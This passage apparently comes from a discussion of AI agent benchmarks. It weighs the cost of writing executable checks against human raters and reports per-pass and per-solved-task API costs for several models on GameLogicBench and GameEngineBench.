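Executable checks avoid these drawbacks, but somebody has to write and test them. If that takes 40 hours for one task, as it did for some tasks in Terminal-Bench, and three raters would need 34 minutes in total to judge one build, the checks start saving people's time after about 70 builds. A benchmark that tests 20 configurations would pass that point with four attempts each, or 80 builds, but not with one.

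Those extra attempts also cost money. One pass through the 72 tasks in *GameLogicBench* cost $443 with Claude Opus 5, so three passes would cost about $1,330. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 cost $3.59 for one pass and solved 31.9% of the tasks. In *GameEngineBench*, Claude Fable 5 cost $42.20 for each task it solved and GPT-5.5 at high effort cost $7.01, although the results weren't enough to establish which model was better. More attempts with Claude Fable 5 would help settle that, but its price makes them less likely.
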